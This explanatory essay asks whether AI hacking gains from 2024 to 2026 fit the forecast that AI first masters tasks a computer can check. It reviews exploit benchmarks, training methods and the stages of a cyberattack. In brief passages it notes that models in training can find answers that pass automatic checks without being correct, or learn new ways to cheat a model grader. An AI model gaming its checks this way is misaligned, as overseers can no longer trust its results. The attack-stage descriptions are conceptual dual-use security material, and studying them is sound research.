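# AI hacking ability from 2024 to 2026 as a test of the claim that AI masters checkable tasks first

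## Background: automatic checks, training by trial, and the parts of a cyberattack

Large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are AI systems that produce text, including computer code. When someone lets a model issue commands on a computer, the model can attempt much of what a human hacker does, such as reading a program's code, looking for a mistake in it, and writing a second program that exploits the mistake. The first models that researchers tested on specialised security work struggled with it, partly because they could not run code. By April 2026 Anthropic, which makes Claude, had a model that *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) called "strikingly capable at computer security tasks".

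In 2025 the AI researchers Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, and Andrej Karpathy, in *Verifiability*, argued that AI improves fastest at tasks whose results a computer can check. This may explain the change in AI's hacking ability, since a computer can seemingly check whether a hack worked, for example by detecting that a program crashed or that an intruder read a secret file. Whether the argument fits hacking depends on how developers train AI models and what an attack consists of.

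### Training by repeated attempts

Developers build a language model in two phases. In the first, the model learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text. The training program adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until the predictions are good. The second phase includes reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, each answer gets a score, and the training program adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. In the older form of this training, the score comes from another model that has learned to predict which answers people prefer.

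*Tulu 3* (2024), a report on training openly available models, replaced that learned judge with a simple program that checks whether the answer is right, and named the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. An answer that passes earns a fixed reward, and any other answer earns nothing. *The Past Is Not Past* (April 2026) called this the "dominant paradigm" in reinforcement learning for language models and attributed its success to the simplicity of the reward.

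In *DeepSeek-R1*, the Chinese company DeepSeek-AI (2025) published the details of a large run of this kind. At each step, the training program drew 32 questions in fields such as mathematics and programming, and the model wrote 16 attempts at each. The attempts differed because a model picks its words partly at random. Programs graded every attempt, by comparing the final answer with the known one for mathematics problems and by running the code against test cases for programming problems. The grade did not depend on whether the reasoning was sound.

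The update compares each attempt with the others at the same question. If r is an attempt's reward, the training program computes

advantage = (r − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group.

Suppose that 4 of the 16 attempts pass, and that passing earns 1 and failing 0. (This example omits the reward DeepSeek-AI also gave for laying the answer out in the required format.) The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each passing attempt gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each failing one about −0.6. The training program makes the words of the passing attempts more likely and those of the failing attempts less likely, but limits how far one update can move the model. Then it draws new questions. DeepSeek-AI ran 10,400 of these steps, or roughly five million attempts. During training, the model's success rate on a single try at the 2024 AIME, a hard American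 mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

If all 16 attempts at a hacking task fail, every reward equals the average, and the update does not reinforce any of them. Even with a perfect check, the model can therefore learn only from tasks it already solves now and then.

In *Improving LLM Agents with Reinforcement Learning on Cryptographic CTF Challenges*, Muzsai, Imolai and Lukács (2025) applied training by trial to capture-the-flag puzzles, in which the solver must find and use a weakness to recover a hidden string of text, called the flag. A program checks each answer by comparing the submitted string with the true one. The researchers generated 5,000 code-breaking puzzles and trained a small open model from Meta on them. At each training step, the model made eight attempts at each of four puzzles. Over about 250 steps, the share of attempts that recovered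 the flag rose from 10% to 30%.

The training succeeded only when it was limited to easy puzzles. On harder ones, the model found the flag so rarely that training pushed it towards the smaller rewards: 0.1 for an answer in the right format, 0.2 for a well-formed request to run code, and 0.5 for code that ran without an error. An attempt could earn 0.8 from these without getting close to the flag, which was worth 1.0. The experiment was small and used a model well behind the leaders of its day. It shows that the training loop can run on hacking tasks but leaves open whether the large companies' models owe their hacking ability to it.

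The other weak point is the check. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) names only one way the method can fail: the model finds answers that pass without being correct, such as code that exploits gaps in the tests. This failure is serious because the training program uses only the result of the check, so it reinforces a trick that passes the check just as much as it reinforces a real solution.

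### Why checking can be easier than doing

Wei uses sudoku as an example of a task that is easier to check than to do. Solving a puzzle means trying many candidates against the rules, while anyone can check a finished grid in a minute by reading along the rows, columns and boxes. The difference in effort varies widely between tasks. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as adding them. A new diet is harder to check than to propose, because a person can describe one in a sentence but it would take years to find out whether it does people any good.

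People can also widen the gap by doing work in advance. A mathematics problem with an answer key takes seconds to mark, and a programming exercise with thorough test cases takes little longer. But somebody has to write the key or the tests first, and people can easily overlook that work when they call a task checkable.

Like sudoku solutions, memory corruption errors, in which a program reads or writes parts of the computer's memory that it should leave alone, can be hard to find but easy to check. In February 2026, Carlini, Lucas and colleagues (2026), writing for Anthropic, described a case in CGIF, a small library for handling GIF images. The library was written on the assumption that an image's data would always shrink when compressed, which is nearly always true. Claude Opus 4.6, the model they were testing, worked out from the compression method that certain unusual images grow instead,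 and that such an image would overflow the memory set aside for it. Finding the error required an understanding of the algorithm, and tests that ran every line of the library could still have missed it, but confirming it took one image file and one run of the program.

Carlini and colleagues chose to hunt for memory corruption for this reason. A crash reveals the error, and if the program does not crash, a sanitizer (extra code that reports forbidden memory access as it happens) can catch it. A logic error, such as a website showing one customer another customer's bills, leaves the program running normally. Many crashes are harmless, however, so the team had the model sort and rank the ones it found, and human researchers validated each flaw before reporting it.

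An attacker's work is also generally easier to check than a defender's. One input that crashes a program proves the program has a flaw, but a defender would have to rule out every possible input to prove it has none.

### Flaws, exploits and the tests built on them

The US standards agency NIST has a glossary that lists more than a dozen definitions of *vulnerability* from official documents. Most describe a weakness that someone could exploit or trigger, and many cover an organisation's procedures as well as its software. In this wide sense, a help desk that resets passwords for any caller has a vulnerability. Research on AI hacking mostly concerns a narrower kind, a flaw in software or its configuration that lets someone do what they should not be able to do.

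An exploit is a tool that misuses a vulnerability to attack a system, according to the course notes for Brooklyn College's *Information Security*. A proof of concept is an input that only demonstrates the vulnerability, usually by triggering a crash, and gains the attacker nothing.

Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, found a large gap between producing a proof of concept and producing an exploit. They gave several of Anthropic's models 18 security fixes for the part of the Firefox browser that runs JavaScript, the programming language of web pages. The models had to work backwards from each fix to the flaw. A proof of concept counted if it crashed the old version of the software but not the corrected one, which showed that the model had hit the intended flaw. An exploit had to read a random secret from a file that the software should have kept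 out of reach, and it too had to work only on the old version. Claude Opus 4.8 produced proofs of concept for 11 of the 18 flaws and exploits for two. Claude Mythos Preview, the strongest model in the test, produced proofs of concept for 14 and exploits for eight. A claim that an AI "hacked" a program could refer to either result.

The flaws in that test were n-days, which are publicly known but still unpatched on some machines. The letter n stands for the number of days since the flaw became public. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about. NIST's *Zero-Day Attack* entry defines a zero-day attack as one that exploits a previously unknown vulnerability. N-days account for a large share of the damage from attacks, and attackers can use the published fix to locate the flaw. The WannaCry attack of 2017 came 59 days after Microsoft released the fix for the flaw it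 used.

Capture-the-flag tasks typically involve one program, one website or one cipher. To test attacks that cross several machines, testers build a cyber range, a simulated computer network where multi-step attacks can be tried without harming anyone. The UK government's AI Security Institute writes in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that it has made its tests harder since 2023 because models kept improving, moving from questions in a chat window to capture-the-flag tasks and then to simulated multi-step attacks.

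A model on its own only produces text. Its scaffold is the software that lets it run commands, keep notes and try again. In the Firefox test, Xiao and colleagues kept the scaffold to little more than a command line and a text editor on an isolated machine. They allowed three trials per flaw, each limited to three million tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. With more tools, more trials or a higher token limit, the same model might well have scored higher. A reported score therefore reflects the scaffold, the number of trials and the token limit as well as the model, and scores from tests with different setups are hard to compare.

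### The stages of an attack

Writing an exploit is one part of breaking into an organisation. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, were worried because Mythos Preview could also combine the parts into complete attack chains. Security professionals divide such a chain in various ways, but most versions contain the following stages.

1. In reconnaissance, the attacker learns which machines, software and people the target has.
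2. Finding a flaw means discovering a vulnerability in something the target runs, or picking a known one that the target has not yet patched.
3. Building an exploit turns that flaw into a program that works reliably for the attacker.
4. With initial access, the attacker gains control of a first machine or account, through the exploit or by a cheaper route such as a stolen password.
5. Gaining privileges takes the attacker from an ordinary user's rights to an administrator's.
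6. Moving through the network means using the first machine to reach others that hold something more valuable.
7. Staying hidden is the work of not alerting the people and programs that watch for intruders.
8. On reaching the objective, the attacker does what the attack was for, such as copying data or locking it up for ransom.

Real attacks rarely follow the list in order. Someone who buys a working password can skip the second and third stages, and staying hidden is a concern throughout. The stages also require different skills. Xiao and colleagues point out that finding targets, delivering the exploit and evading detection all take time and resources, but that building the exploit has historically depended most on scarce experts. A computer can also check within seconds or minutes whether an attempt at building an exploit worked, which is much less true of some of the other stages.

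Models improved quickly at that stage. Claude Opus 4.5, which predates the two models above, produced proofs of concept for only two of the same 18 Firefox fixes. Anthropic reported these figures for its own models, but automatic grading makes them harder to inflate than scores from a human judge would be.

Such figures cannot show whether AI hacking ability rose quickly because hacking is checkable. Training against automatic checks may have driven the rise, as the argument of 2025 would suggest. But Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model, and Carlini and colleagues report that it performs strongly across the board, so its hacking ability might have improved along with its other abilities. Researchers can also most easily build tests from the hacking tasks that a computer can check, so progress on those tasks would be the most visible even if progress elsewhere were just as fast.

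## What the forecasts claim and what would count against them

### Wei's law and Karpathy's conditions

In July 2025 Wei proposed that the ease of training AI to do a task is "proportional to how verifiable the task is", and that AI will eventually solve every task that is possible to solve and easy to verify. He called this verifier's law and broke verifiability into five properties.

1. Objective truth: everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
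2. Fast checking: a check takes a few seconds.
3. Scalable checking: many solutions can go through the check at once.
4. Low noise: the result of the check closely tracks the real quality of the solution.
5. Continuous reward: the check can rank solutions from better to worse, and does not only pass or fail them.

The Firefox exploit test described above has most of these properties. Nobody can dispute whether a model recovered the secret, testers can run many copies of the browser side by side, and a lucky guess is practically impossible. The test lacks a continuous reward, because an exploit that almost works scores the same as no exploit. Wei answers that averaging pass-or-fail results over many problems gives a smooth score. That helps to compare two models, but a model that fails every attempt at a hard problem still learns nothing from that problem. In a conference talk summarised by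 AI Engineer (2026), the security researcher David Brumley arranged exploitation as a ladder that runs from triggering a flaw, through a crash and control over memory, to running any code the attacker likes. Many rungs have their own observable test of success, so a training program can partly make up for the missing continuous reward by rewarding a model for each of those rungs it reaches.

Wei's reason for the law is that a developer who can check solutions can also build a training environment. A neural network learns most when it gets many updates that each carry a lot of information. He thinks fast iteration is why progress has been much faster in the digital world than in the physical one.

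Karpathy reached a similar view by comparing AI with earlier computing. In the 1980s, he argues, the best predictor of whether computers would take over a job was whether a programmer could write down exact rules for it, as with typing or bookkeeping. Developers now write down an objective and let training find the program, so the best predictor is whether a machine can check that the objective has been met. He says that how far an AI can "practice" a task depends on three conditions: the AI can start again after a failed attempt (resettable), it can make many attempts (efficient), and an automatic process can score each one (rewardable). Willison (2025) quoted the central passage of this argument on his blog on 16 November.

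The two lists mostly overlap, but only Karpathy's includes resetting and only Wei's includes noise. Resetting matters for hacking because a wrong move may alert the defenders, who then lock the intruder out and prevent a second attempt. An intruder on a company's network learns within seconds whether a stolen password works, which is a good check by Wei's criteria. By Karpathy's criteria, the same task is poor for practice unless someone builds a copy of the network that can be restored after each try.

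### Weak, ordinal and proportional versions

"AI masters checkable tasks first" can mean at least three things. The weak claim is that developers can train AI on tasks with an automatic check. The ordinal claim is that, of two tasks, AI improves sooner on the more checkable one. The proportional claim is that AI's speed of improvement on a task is proportional to how checkable the task is, so AI improves twice as fast on a task that is twice as checkable.

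Hardly anyone disputes the weak claim. DeepSeek-AI's training run supports it for mathematics, and the small experiment on code-breaking puzzles supports it for at least one kind of hacking task. But the claim is of little use for forecasting, because AI might improve just as quickly on uncheckable tasks through some other method.

Karpathy predicts the order in which AI will master tasks, writing that the more verifiable a task is, "the more amenable it is to automation". He expects AI to improve rapidly at checkable tasks, perhaps surpassing the best human experts, but to lag at creative and strategic work and at tasks that combine real-world knowledge, context and common sense. For those tasks, AI has to rely on imitating people or on skills that carry over from other training, and he does not count on the carry-over ("fingers crossed").

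Wei makes the ordinal claim too, since he expects a "jagged edge" where AI is much smarter at verifiable tasks. He uses "proportional", the word that suggests the strongest version of the claim, to describe how easy a task is to train rather than how quickly AI will master it. A company can neglect a task that would be easy to train, and Karpathy added in 2026 that the laboratories' choice of what to train on also matters. Another version of the essay, included in Wei's *Life lessons from reinforcement learning*, says the law makes no claim about how long AI would take to solve a problem. He seems to mean computing time there, because he is comparing his law with a famous open question about computation, so the passage does not withdraw a forecast about calendar years. His only forecast of that kind is the loose one that any solvable problem with all five properties will be solved "in the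 next few years".

### Four predictions about hacking

Neither post mentions hacking, so the predictions have to come from applying the argument to it.

If the argument holds, AI's hacking ability should have grown faster than its ability in fields where results are hard to check. Fast growth in hacking alone would not show this. Equal improvement at work such as business strategy or giving advice, over the same period and on a comparable scale, would count against the forecast. Such a comparison is difficult because fields without good checks usually lack good measurements too.

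Defensive security may be the best comparison, since it draws on much of the same knowledge as attack. The blogger hsaghir (2026) describes a defensive AI that dismisses an alert as harmless. Whether it missed a real intrusion may not be known until months later, when stolen data turns up for sale, and until then training has no result to reward. Epp, in *Winning the AI Cyber Race*, adds the problem of false alarms. Suppose a company logs a million events a day, of which ten are malicious, and its detector catches 99% of malicious events but also flags 1% of harmless ones. It then raises roughly 10,000 false alarms a day, and only about one alert in a thousand is real. A model trained on those alerts as if they were all real would learn mostly from false alarms.

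Some defensive work is easier to check. Epp points out that defenders can plant fake passwords that no honest user would touch, or replay recorded attacks to see whether a detection rule fires. His argument implies that AI should improve at these tasks sooner than at judging ambiguous alerts. If it did not, that would count against the forecast, even in a field that looks favourable to it.

By the same reasoning, models should get good at the well-checked stages of an attack, such as building an exploit, before the poorly checked ones, such as staying hidden. The forecast would fail if models had learned to evade defenders as early and as quickly as they learned to write exploits. Finding the predicted order would be weaker evidence for the forecast, because the well-checked stages could also be the easier ones. Human experience suggests that exploits are harder, though, since writing them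 takes scarce experts, while far less skilled criminals manage to buy a stolen password and log in with it. If AI mastered exploit-writing before it could do what ordinary intruders do, difficulty for humans would be a bad guide to the order, and verifiability would predict it much better.

Another prediction concerns where the check was available. Kim's *Rethinking Verifiability* separates two situations that people often treat as one. In the first, the problem itself comes with a check, so the AI can keep guessing until something passes. Google's AlphaEvolve works this way on problems such as finding the smallest hexagon that holds eleven hexagons of side one. In the second, developers have an answer key for the training problems and hope the skill transfers to new problems for which nobody has the key. Competition mathematics is the usual example. Exploit-writing can have a check in both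 situations, because a program can score attempts during training and an attacker can later see whether the exploit works.

The forecast therefore implies larger gains on tasks where an oracle was present in training, in use or in both. Equal gains on tasks that had no oracle at either point would count against it, as would finding that models do no better when they can test their own attempts. Epp concludes from a comparison of two systems that "the verifier is the variable." A Google system that reconstructs security incidents from logs was right in about 12% of the findings it reported, while a Microsoft system that classifies Windows drivers, with tools to check each of its claims, reached 98%. But the two systems did different jobs, and one job may be harder. A convincing test would compare the same model on the same task with and without the check.

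The most direct way to test whether reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards drove hacking ability would be to train the same model with and without it, which only a developer could afford to do with a leading model. A cruder test is whether hacking ability grew faster once this training became common. Karpathy wrote in his review of 2025 (quoted in Willison, 2025) that it became a major stage of training that year. If it drove hacking ability, growth should have sped up at about that time or soon after. Equally fast growth beforehand would suggest another cause.

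Karpathy allows for skills that carry over, so someone can explain a gain on an unchecked task as a by-product of training on checked ones. Neither he nor Wei limits how much can carry over. A modest gain on an unchecked task therefore can't show whether the forecasts are wrong. Only a gain as large as those on checked tasks would count seriously against them.

Finally, an unreliable oracle should produce weaker gains or the wrong ones. Suppose a check wrongly accepts a share a of failed attempts and wrongly rejects a share b of real solutions, at random. With a reward of 1 for passing, a real solution earns 1 − b on average and a failure earns a, so the advantage of really solving the task is

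(1 − b) − a = 1 − a − b.

With a at 0.1 and b at 0.2, this comes to 0.7, compared with 1 for a perfect check. Training still pushes in the right direction, but less efficiently, and more attempts can make up for some of the loss. Errors that follow a pattern are worse, because if one trick always passes, the model will tend to learn either the trick or a real solution, whichever it finds more often.

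Checks are noisy even in mathematics, the leading example of this kind of training. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) reports that simple rule-based checkers were not accurate enough on widely used sets of short-answer problems, which should be easy to mark. Using a trained model as the checker can improve accuracy but may give the model in training new ways to cheat. Rapid progress is therefore possible with some noise, and the forecast is about how much. In hacking, a crash is a noisy sign of a serious flaw. If models trained or guided only by crashes found serious flaws just as well as models with a stricter check, noise would matter less than Wei supposes.

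### Forecasts made before the results

Much of the evidence on AI hacking dates from 2024 and early 2025, before either post appeared. Agreement with these earlier results is retrodiction, which is much weaker evidence than a successful prediction because an author can shape an idea to fit known results. Wei openly argues from past results, pointing out that AI has solved most of the benchmarks people have proposed, though he also notes that benchmarks without an easy check would struggle to become popular.

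Older hacking results have some value as a test because neither author used them as an example, so they did not visibly shape the argument. Their value is limited because hacking is close to programming, which Karpathy does use as an example, and both men could have known how models were doing on security puzzles. Results from after November 2025, such as the jump on the Firefox fixes between Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Mythos Preview, are a cleaner test.

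The security writer Bruce Schneier made a similar forecast about hacking in spring 2021. He wrote in the Belfer Center's *Exploring a World of AI Hackers* that AIs could already find exploitable flaws in software but were "still not very good at it". He expected them to improve because the problem involves an "enormous amount of input data, pattern matching, and goals that permit reinforcement", which suits machine learning, and wrote that they "will soon surpass humans".

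Schneier (2021) argued in *When AIs Start Hacking*, posted on 26 April, that before an AI can invent a new hack, someone has to put the system's rules into a form a computer can process, give the AI a goal, and supply feedback on how well it is doing. Chess meets all three conditions perfectly. Most other systems are ambiguous, which he called a "near-term security defense". His argument is recognisably the ordinal claim, made four years before Wei's post and more than a year before the release of ChatGPT.

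The prediction deserves some credit, though less than its wording first suggests. He wrote "soon" but gave no date. The ability to check results is only one of his three reasons, and abundant data might have been enough on its own. He didn't single out software, since he also expected AI to find loopholes in tax codes and financial rules, which he considered well specified and almost entirely digital too. He also warned that AI advances in a "discontinuous and counterintuitive" way, with tasks often being harder or easier than they seem, and that warning would be compatible with nearly any order of events.

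Epp applied Wei's law to hacking in an undated post, probably from late 2025. He argues that an attacker's questions have yes-or-no answers, such as whether the exploit worked or whether the data came out. He writes, "AI will win where verification is easy. Defense will lose where verification is hard." Most of his evidence comes from contest and benchmark results that were already public, so the post is more useful for explaining those results than for testing predictions.

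The most useful forecast for testing the order of the stages is *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs* (Heelan, 18 January 2026). Heelan, who had just run his own exploit-writing experiments, considered a hacking task "industrialised" when an organisation's output depends on how much computation it buys rather than how many hackers it employs. He wrote that this requires an AI that can search for solutions without human help and has an accurate, fast and automatic way to verify them. He called exploit development "the ideal case".

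Heelan then made a point similar to Karpathy's about resetting. An attacker can develop an exploit offline, fail many times in private and use only the version that works. But getting into a live network, moving through it, keeping access and copying data out all require some searching on the victim's own machines, where one wrong action can end the operation. Heelan was less sure that AI could do these tasks, though he thought it would be odd if it couldn't. He suggested that an early sign would be companies successfully selling AI that does all the work of the engineers who keep large online services running. Those engineers also work on live systems, where a mistake such as deleting the main database cannot be undone.

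Heelan's remarks about exploits partly described what he had already seen, but his doubts about live networks were a forecast, which results from the rest of 2026 can help test. If models become reliable inside defended networks as quickly as they did at writing exploits, the chance to practise offline matters less than he thought.

### No unit and no rate

The proportional claim needs numbers for verifiability and speed, and the posts by Wei and Karpathy contain neither. *Security Forecast* (Dean, April 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, does forecast a rate. It estimates a "hacking horizon", the time T such that an AI can do half of the hacking tasks that take a top five-person team time T, at no greater cost. For the best model inside a fictional leading American company, Dean put the horizon at 10 minutes in December 2024, 50 minutes in December 2025 and five hours in December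 2026. That is a thirtyfold rise in two years, or a doubling about every five months. For the same dates, he estimated scores of 40%, 80% and 100% on Cybench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag tasks.

Dean did not use verifiability to derive those numbers. He fitted a standard growth curve to the test scores and converted them into horizons, and for later dates he assumed that hacking would advance along with AI's ability to speed up AI research. He did allow for capture-the-flag tasks being better specified than real work and known to have a solution, so he gave a model that solved every puzzle up to 25 hours long a horizon of only five hours. If hacking ability grew as he predicted, that would fit Wei's view, but it would fit a general improvement in AI equally well. To tell the two apart, one would need to know how fast less checkable abilities grew.

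The missing unit also weakens the claim about order. Wei gives five properties but no weights, so one task clearly ranks above another only if it is at least as good on all five and better on at least one. Many pairs of tasks don't meet that condition. For example, a crash detector gives quick results and a model can often trigger it, but it is noisy. Recovering a secret is a far more reliable sign of success, but a model may almost never do it. Which of these is "more verifiable" depends on how much noise matters relative to the other properties.

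Epp and Heelan both start from the value of an automatic check, but they disagree about stealing data. Epp counts it among the attacker's easily checked goals, because the data either came out or did not. Heelan considers it doubtful because the attacker may get only one try. Rapid progress at stealing data from defended networks would therefore look like a success for Epp's reading and a surprise on Heelan's. Wei limits the law to tasks that are "possible to solve", so a defender of the law can always call an unsolved task impossible instead of counting it as evidence against the law.

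A fair test therefore has to rank the stages of an attack by how well success at each can be checked, before anyone looks at how fast models improved at them. It can use only pairs of stages that clearly differ in how well they can be checked.

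## Which stages of an attack can be checked automatically

A computer can check almost perfectly whether an exploit works, but it can hardly check whether an intruder stayed hidden, whether a trick would fool an employee, or whether stolen data is valuable. The table below rates each stage of an attack on Wei's five criteria. He did not apply them to hacking, so the ratings are judgements based on his definitions. They assume a developer has built a copy of the target wherever possible. Three stages have two rows each because the check depends on what the attacker does.

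| Stage | Objective truth | Fast | Scalable | Low noise | Continuous reward | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | A program can compare the findings with a full list of the copy's machines and software, but people may disagree about which findings matter. |
| Finding a memory flaw | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | A crash proves that there is a fault, but the fault may be harmless. |
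| Finding a web or logic flaw | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | Somebody first has to write down what the software should forbid. |
| Building an exploit | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | The exploit does the forbidden thing or it doesn't, and several steps on the way have their own checks. |
| Initial access by exploit or password | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | On a copy of the machine, the attempt works or fails within seconds. |
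| Initial access by deceiving a person | Yes | No | No | No | No | Each trial needs a new person and may take days, and people differ. |
| Gaining privileges | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | A tester can plant a secret that only an administrator can read. |
| Moving through a network | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | A simulation can record each machine reached, but every attempt needs a whole network. |
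| Staying hidden | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | Defenders who raise no alarm may have noticed nothing, or may be watching. |
| Copying or locking data | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | A program can count the files that the attacker copied or locked. |
| Choosing valuable data | No | No | No | No | Partly | The value depends on the buyer or on later use. |

The ratings are coarse, but some stages rank above others however the five criteria are weighted. Building an exploit rates higher than each of staying hidden, deceiving a person and choosing valuable data on four criteria, and equal on the fifth. It also rates higher than moving through a network, but only because a network is slower and more expensive to test, so a difference in AI's progress between those two stages would be weak evidence. Deceiving a person and staying hidden have no clear order. The outcome of deceiving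 a person is plainer, since the person either hands over the password or does not, but a developer can rehearse staying hidden more often.

### Exploits, websites and networks

In *ExploitBench*, Lee and Brumley (2026) built automatic checks for exploits of 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. To test whether an exploit can read memory that a web page should never reach, their grading program puts a new random number there and checks whether the exploit returns it. The program runs this test three times, with a new number and rearranged memory each time, and gives credit only if the exploit passes all three. Grading takes between tens of milliseconds and a few seconds.

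Finding a flaw is harder to check than exploiting it, even within V8. Some of the 41 flaws are in the part of V8 that translates JavaScript into machine instructions while a page is running. A translation error produces incorrect instructions but doesn't necessarily access forbidden memory at that moment. Lee and Brumley found that these flaws rarely caused crashes and that sanitizers missed them too. The table's "yes" for memory flaws therefore applies only to errors that cause a crash or a sanitizer report when the program runs.

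Lee and Brumley treat exploiting a website as essentially a single step, in which the attacker either gets the protected file or database or does not. A tester can plant a secret on the site and check whether the model recovers it. This works for any flaw that exposes the secret, but many logic errors don't. An online shop that lets a customer claim the same refund twice, for example, is running its code exactly as written. To catch this automatically, somebody has to know the refund rule and write a test for it. That test won't help with another shop's discount codes, whereas one sanitizer can serve thousands of programs.

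A planted secret is also a good way to check whether an attacker has gained privileges. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) included 193 tasks on the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls what every other program may do. The model started as a program with few rights inside a simulated computer, and the secret was on a storage device that only the kernel could read. A correct answer showed that the model had broken through the restrictions, and after a failed attempt it could have the machine reset. In a simulated network, testers can put a different secret on each machine to measure how far an intruder got. This requires more computers and more time for each attempt, but the result is just as certain.

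Stealth can't be checked by looking for a recovered secret. A simulation can run detection software and count its alerts, but this only measures how well an attacker evades that software. Human defenders notice different things, and they may watch an intruder for days without revealing that they have spotted it. Lee and Brumley did not score evasion or the ability to keep access.

Deception has a clear outcome but is slow to check. An attacker who emails an employee may wait a day for an answer, and one employee's answer is weak evidence of how the next would react. A developer could have another AI model play the employee, which would be fast and cheap, but training might then produce messages that fool only that model.

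When the goal is to steal valuable data, even the definition of success is unsettled. A customer list may be valuable to a competitor but worthless to a spy. A spy may also need months to learn whether a stolen document was useful.

### One attempt or many

In the table, copying data scores higher than building an exploit, which looks odd because the copying may happen inside a defended network. Wei's criteria, unlike Karpathy's, don't include whether the attacker can try again. Heelan's argument about automated search shows why retries matter.

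One of his two conditions, an automatic check, can be simple to meet. He describes a check for an exploit against a JavaScript program that cannot open network connections. A checking program waits for a connection, runs the exploit and passes it a command to connect. If the connection arrives, the exploit must have worked. The other condition, that the AI can search for a solution by itself, is harder to meet than it sounds, because the AI needs suitable tools and enough judgement to learn from a failed attempt. Otherwise, a larger token budget leads to more repetitions of the same mistake.

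Both conditions can hold and the search may still be impractical, if it has to take place on the victim's own machines. A small calculation shows why. Suppose that each attempt at some task succeeds with probability s = 5%, independently of the others. In private, a failure costs only computing time, and the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − s)ⁿ.

For 100 attempts this is more than 99%. Now suppose that on a live network each attempt also has a probability c = 10% of getting the intruder caught and thrown out. An intruder who keeps trying until one or the other happens succeeds with probability

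s ÷ (s + c) = 5 ÷ 15,

or one in three. More computing power does not raise this figure. Only a better attacker can, by succeeding more often or by making less noise. Heelan makes the same point in words when he writes that his experiments, which exchanged tokens for a wider search, provide less information about live tasks.

He counts even getting in with an exploit as a live task. An attacker can perfect an exploit on a copy, but the real machine may run a slightly different version or its memory may be in a different state. Lee and Brumley likewise don't score whether an exploit would still work when the version is uncertain.

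Attackers can get around the problem in two ways. A criminal who will accept any victim can treat each company as one attempt and move on after being thrown out. The search then resembles the private kind again, although every failure gives defenders a chance to learn. A spy who wants one ministry's files can't switch targets this way. The second way is to have the AI practise in a simulated network that resets after every mistake, which can improve its general skill but can't reveal which alarms a particular company has installed.

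By the table's ratings alone, AI should learn to copy data out of a network at least as soon as it learns to write exploits. Heelan's argument gives a reason this could take longer on live networks, where AI can't retry after a mistake. If it does take longer, the inability to retry would explain the delay better than the quality of the check.

### A ladder of partial success

Brumley (2026), in *Teaching AI to Find Real Vulnerabilities*, separates two kinds of difficulty that a single success rate mixes together. One is the difficulty of the target, which ranges from toy programs to heavily defended software, and the other is what the attacker manages to do with the flaw. For example, crashing a well-defended browser doesn't show that an attacker can take full control of a toy program, or the reverse.

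His ladder measures what the attacker achieves, from triggering a flaw to running their own code. Lee and Brumley turned it into 16 separately checked abilities in five tiers. Much of the ladder concerns V8's sandbox, a barrier inside the engine that confines memory damage to one region. An attacker must first gain control within that region and then break out of it. The table below gives the number of the 41 flaws on which a model reached each level in at least one of three runs. Each run had up to 300 turns, each consisting of one round of thinking and one use of a tool.

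| Level reached | Claude Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs the faulty code | 41 | 41 | 41 | 41 |
| Triggers the flaw | 37 | 27 | 24 | 16 |
| Controls memory inside the sandbox | 35 | 13 | 12 | 0 |
| Reads or changes memory outside it | 21 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Runs the attacker's own code | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first row is weak evidence of ability, because the models received the fix for each flaw, which showed them where the faulty code was. If the test had scored only the last row, the three weaker models would have looked equally incapable. The ladder shows that Opus 4.7 could do things with a flaw that Kimi K2.6 could not.

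In his talk, Brumley gave much higher figures for running code: 30 of 41 flaws for Mythos Preview and 68% for GPT-5.5. According to the published account of the talk, nothing establishes why these figures differ from earlier results. The paper's figures are safer to rely on because it describes its setup in detail.

The ladder matters for training as well as measurement. Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at an exploit and none of them runs the attacker's code, but four gain control of memory. If each rung earns a reward, those four score above the average and the training program reinforces them. The rewards need careful weighting, though, or the model may learn to stop at the lower rungs, as happened with the smaller rewards in the code-breaking experiment.

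All of these levels have fast, automatic checks, yet success rates fall steeply from top to bottom, so a good check does not make a task easy. Testing the forecast requires comparing how fast models improve at different stages, because their current scores mostly reflect how hard the stages are.

### Where the checks go wrong

Crashes are an unreliable guide to how serious a flaw is. Bugcrowd, the security company where Brumley is chief AI and science officer, says that a security team would typically ask for a fix after a crash but not give it high priority, because the attacker has only shown that they can stop the program. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, describe a serious V8 flaw for which the known input crashed only a special version that developers use for testing. The ordinary version reported a harmless error and carried on, so a check that looked only for a crash in that version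 would have rejected the input. GPT-5.4 worked out the underlying mistake, found another input that made the ordinary version read memory it shouldn't, and developed this into an exploit that recovered the secret.

The forecast therefore implies that AI trained on crashes should get better at causing crashes sooner than at finding serious flaws, so the number of crashes may rise without a matching rise in danger. People can sort the serious flaws from the harmless ones, but slowly. Mythos Preview produced 23,019 candidate flaws in open-source software, and by 22 May 2026 outside firms had reviewed 1,900 of them, according to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*. About 91% of the reviewed flaws were real. Review at that pace would be too slow for a training program that needs millions of results.

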